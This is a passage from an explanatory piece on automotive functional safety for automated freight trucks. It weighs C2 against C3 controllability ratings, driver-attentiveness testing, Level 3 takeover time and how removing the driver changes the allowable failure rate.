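Some of the extra spending could be wasted, because a more reliable camera circuit won't help the model recognise a car in the dark. The company might save more lives by spending the same amount on an independent radar or better driver monitoring. Truck makers also get no credit for keeping drivers attentive under a blanket C3 rating, whereas Becker and colleagues reserve C3 for designs that fail to keep the driver engaged.

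However, wrongly choosing C2 is more dangerous than wrongly choosing C3. If the company chooses C2 and drivers turn out to be inattentive, the requirements are too weak for a possibly fatal event, and the shortfall may grow as the model improves and drivers relax. Choosing C3 when drivers are attentive means the company has spent too much.

C3 is therefore the better starting point for missed braking, and C2 is easier to defend for a slow drift with the driver's hands on the wheel. The company could justify a return to C2 for missed braking by testing drivers who have used the system for months and don't know that a failure is coming. The test would need at least 29 drivers, and all of them would have to respond in time. The company could test each driver only once, because a driver who has just been surprised will watch for the next failure.

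### When there is no driver

At Level 3, a person is still available but may be watching a film. Deans and colleagues give 10 seconds as an example of the time allowed to take over, during which the freight truck would travel 290 m. Monitoring at this level checks that the person is in the seat, awake and responsive, not that they are watching the road. A person in this state can help when the system detects in advance that it will reach its limits, but not when the model has missed a car.

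When no one can take over the driving, analysts can either treat the event as uncontrollable or rate the risk by another method that doesn't conform to the standard, according to Shah and Ibarra (2025) in *Controllability and Driving Automation*. Treating the event as uncontrollable also affects parts that have nothing to do with the automation. For example, a headlight controller fails the same way in a driverless truck as in one with a driver, but only a human driver can notice the darkness and slow down. The supplier may therefore have to redevelop the controller to a higher ASIL for the driverless truck.

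Shah and Ibarra want a definition of controllability that also covers vehicles that operate without human intervention. They acknowledge that the new definition would have to preserve the principles of the existing one and avoid introducing new risks.

Removing the driver ends the problem of inattention, but even an inattentive driver catches some failures, and that protection is lost too. In the earlier example, the improved system failed once in 1,000 trips and caused harm on 1.5 trips in 10,000. Without a driver, and if nobody else averted the harm, the same system would cause harm on 10 trips in 10,000. To match the earlier result, it could fail no more than once in about 6,700 trips.
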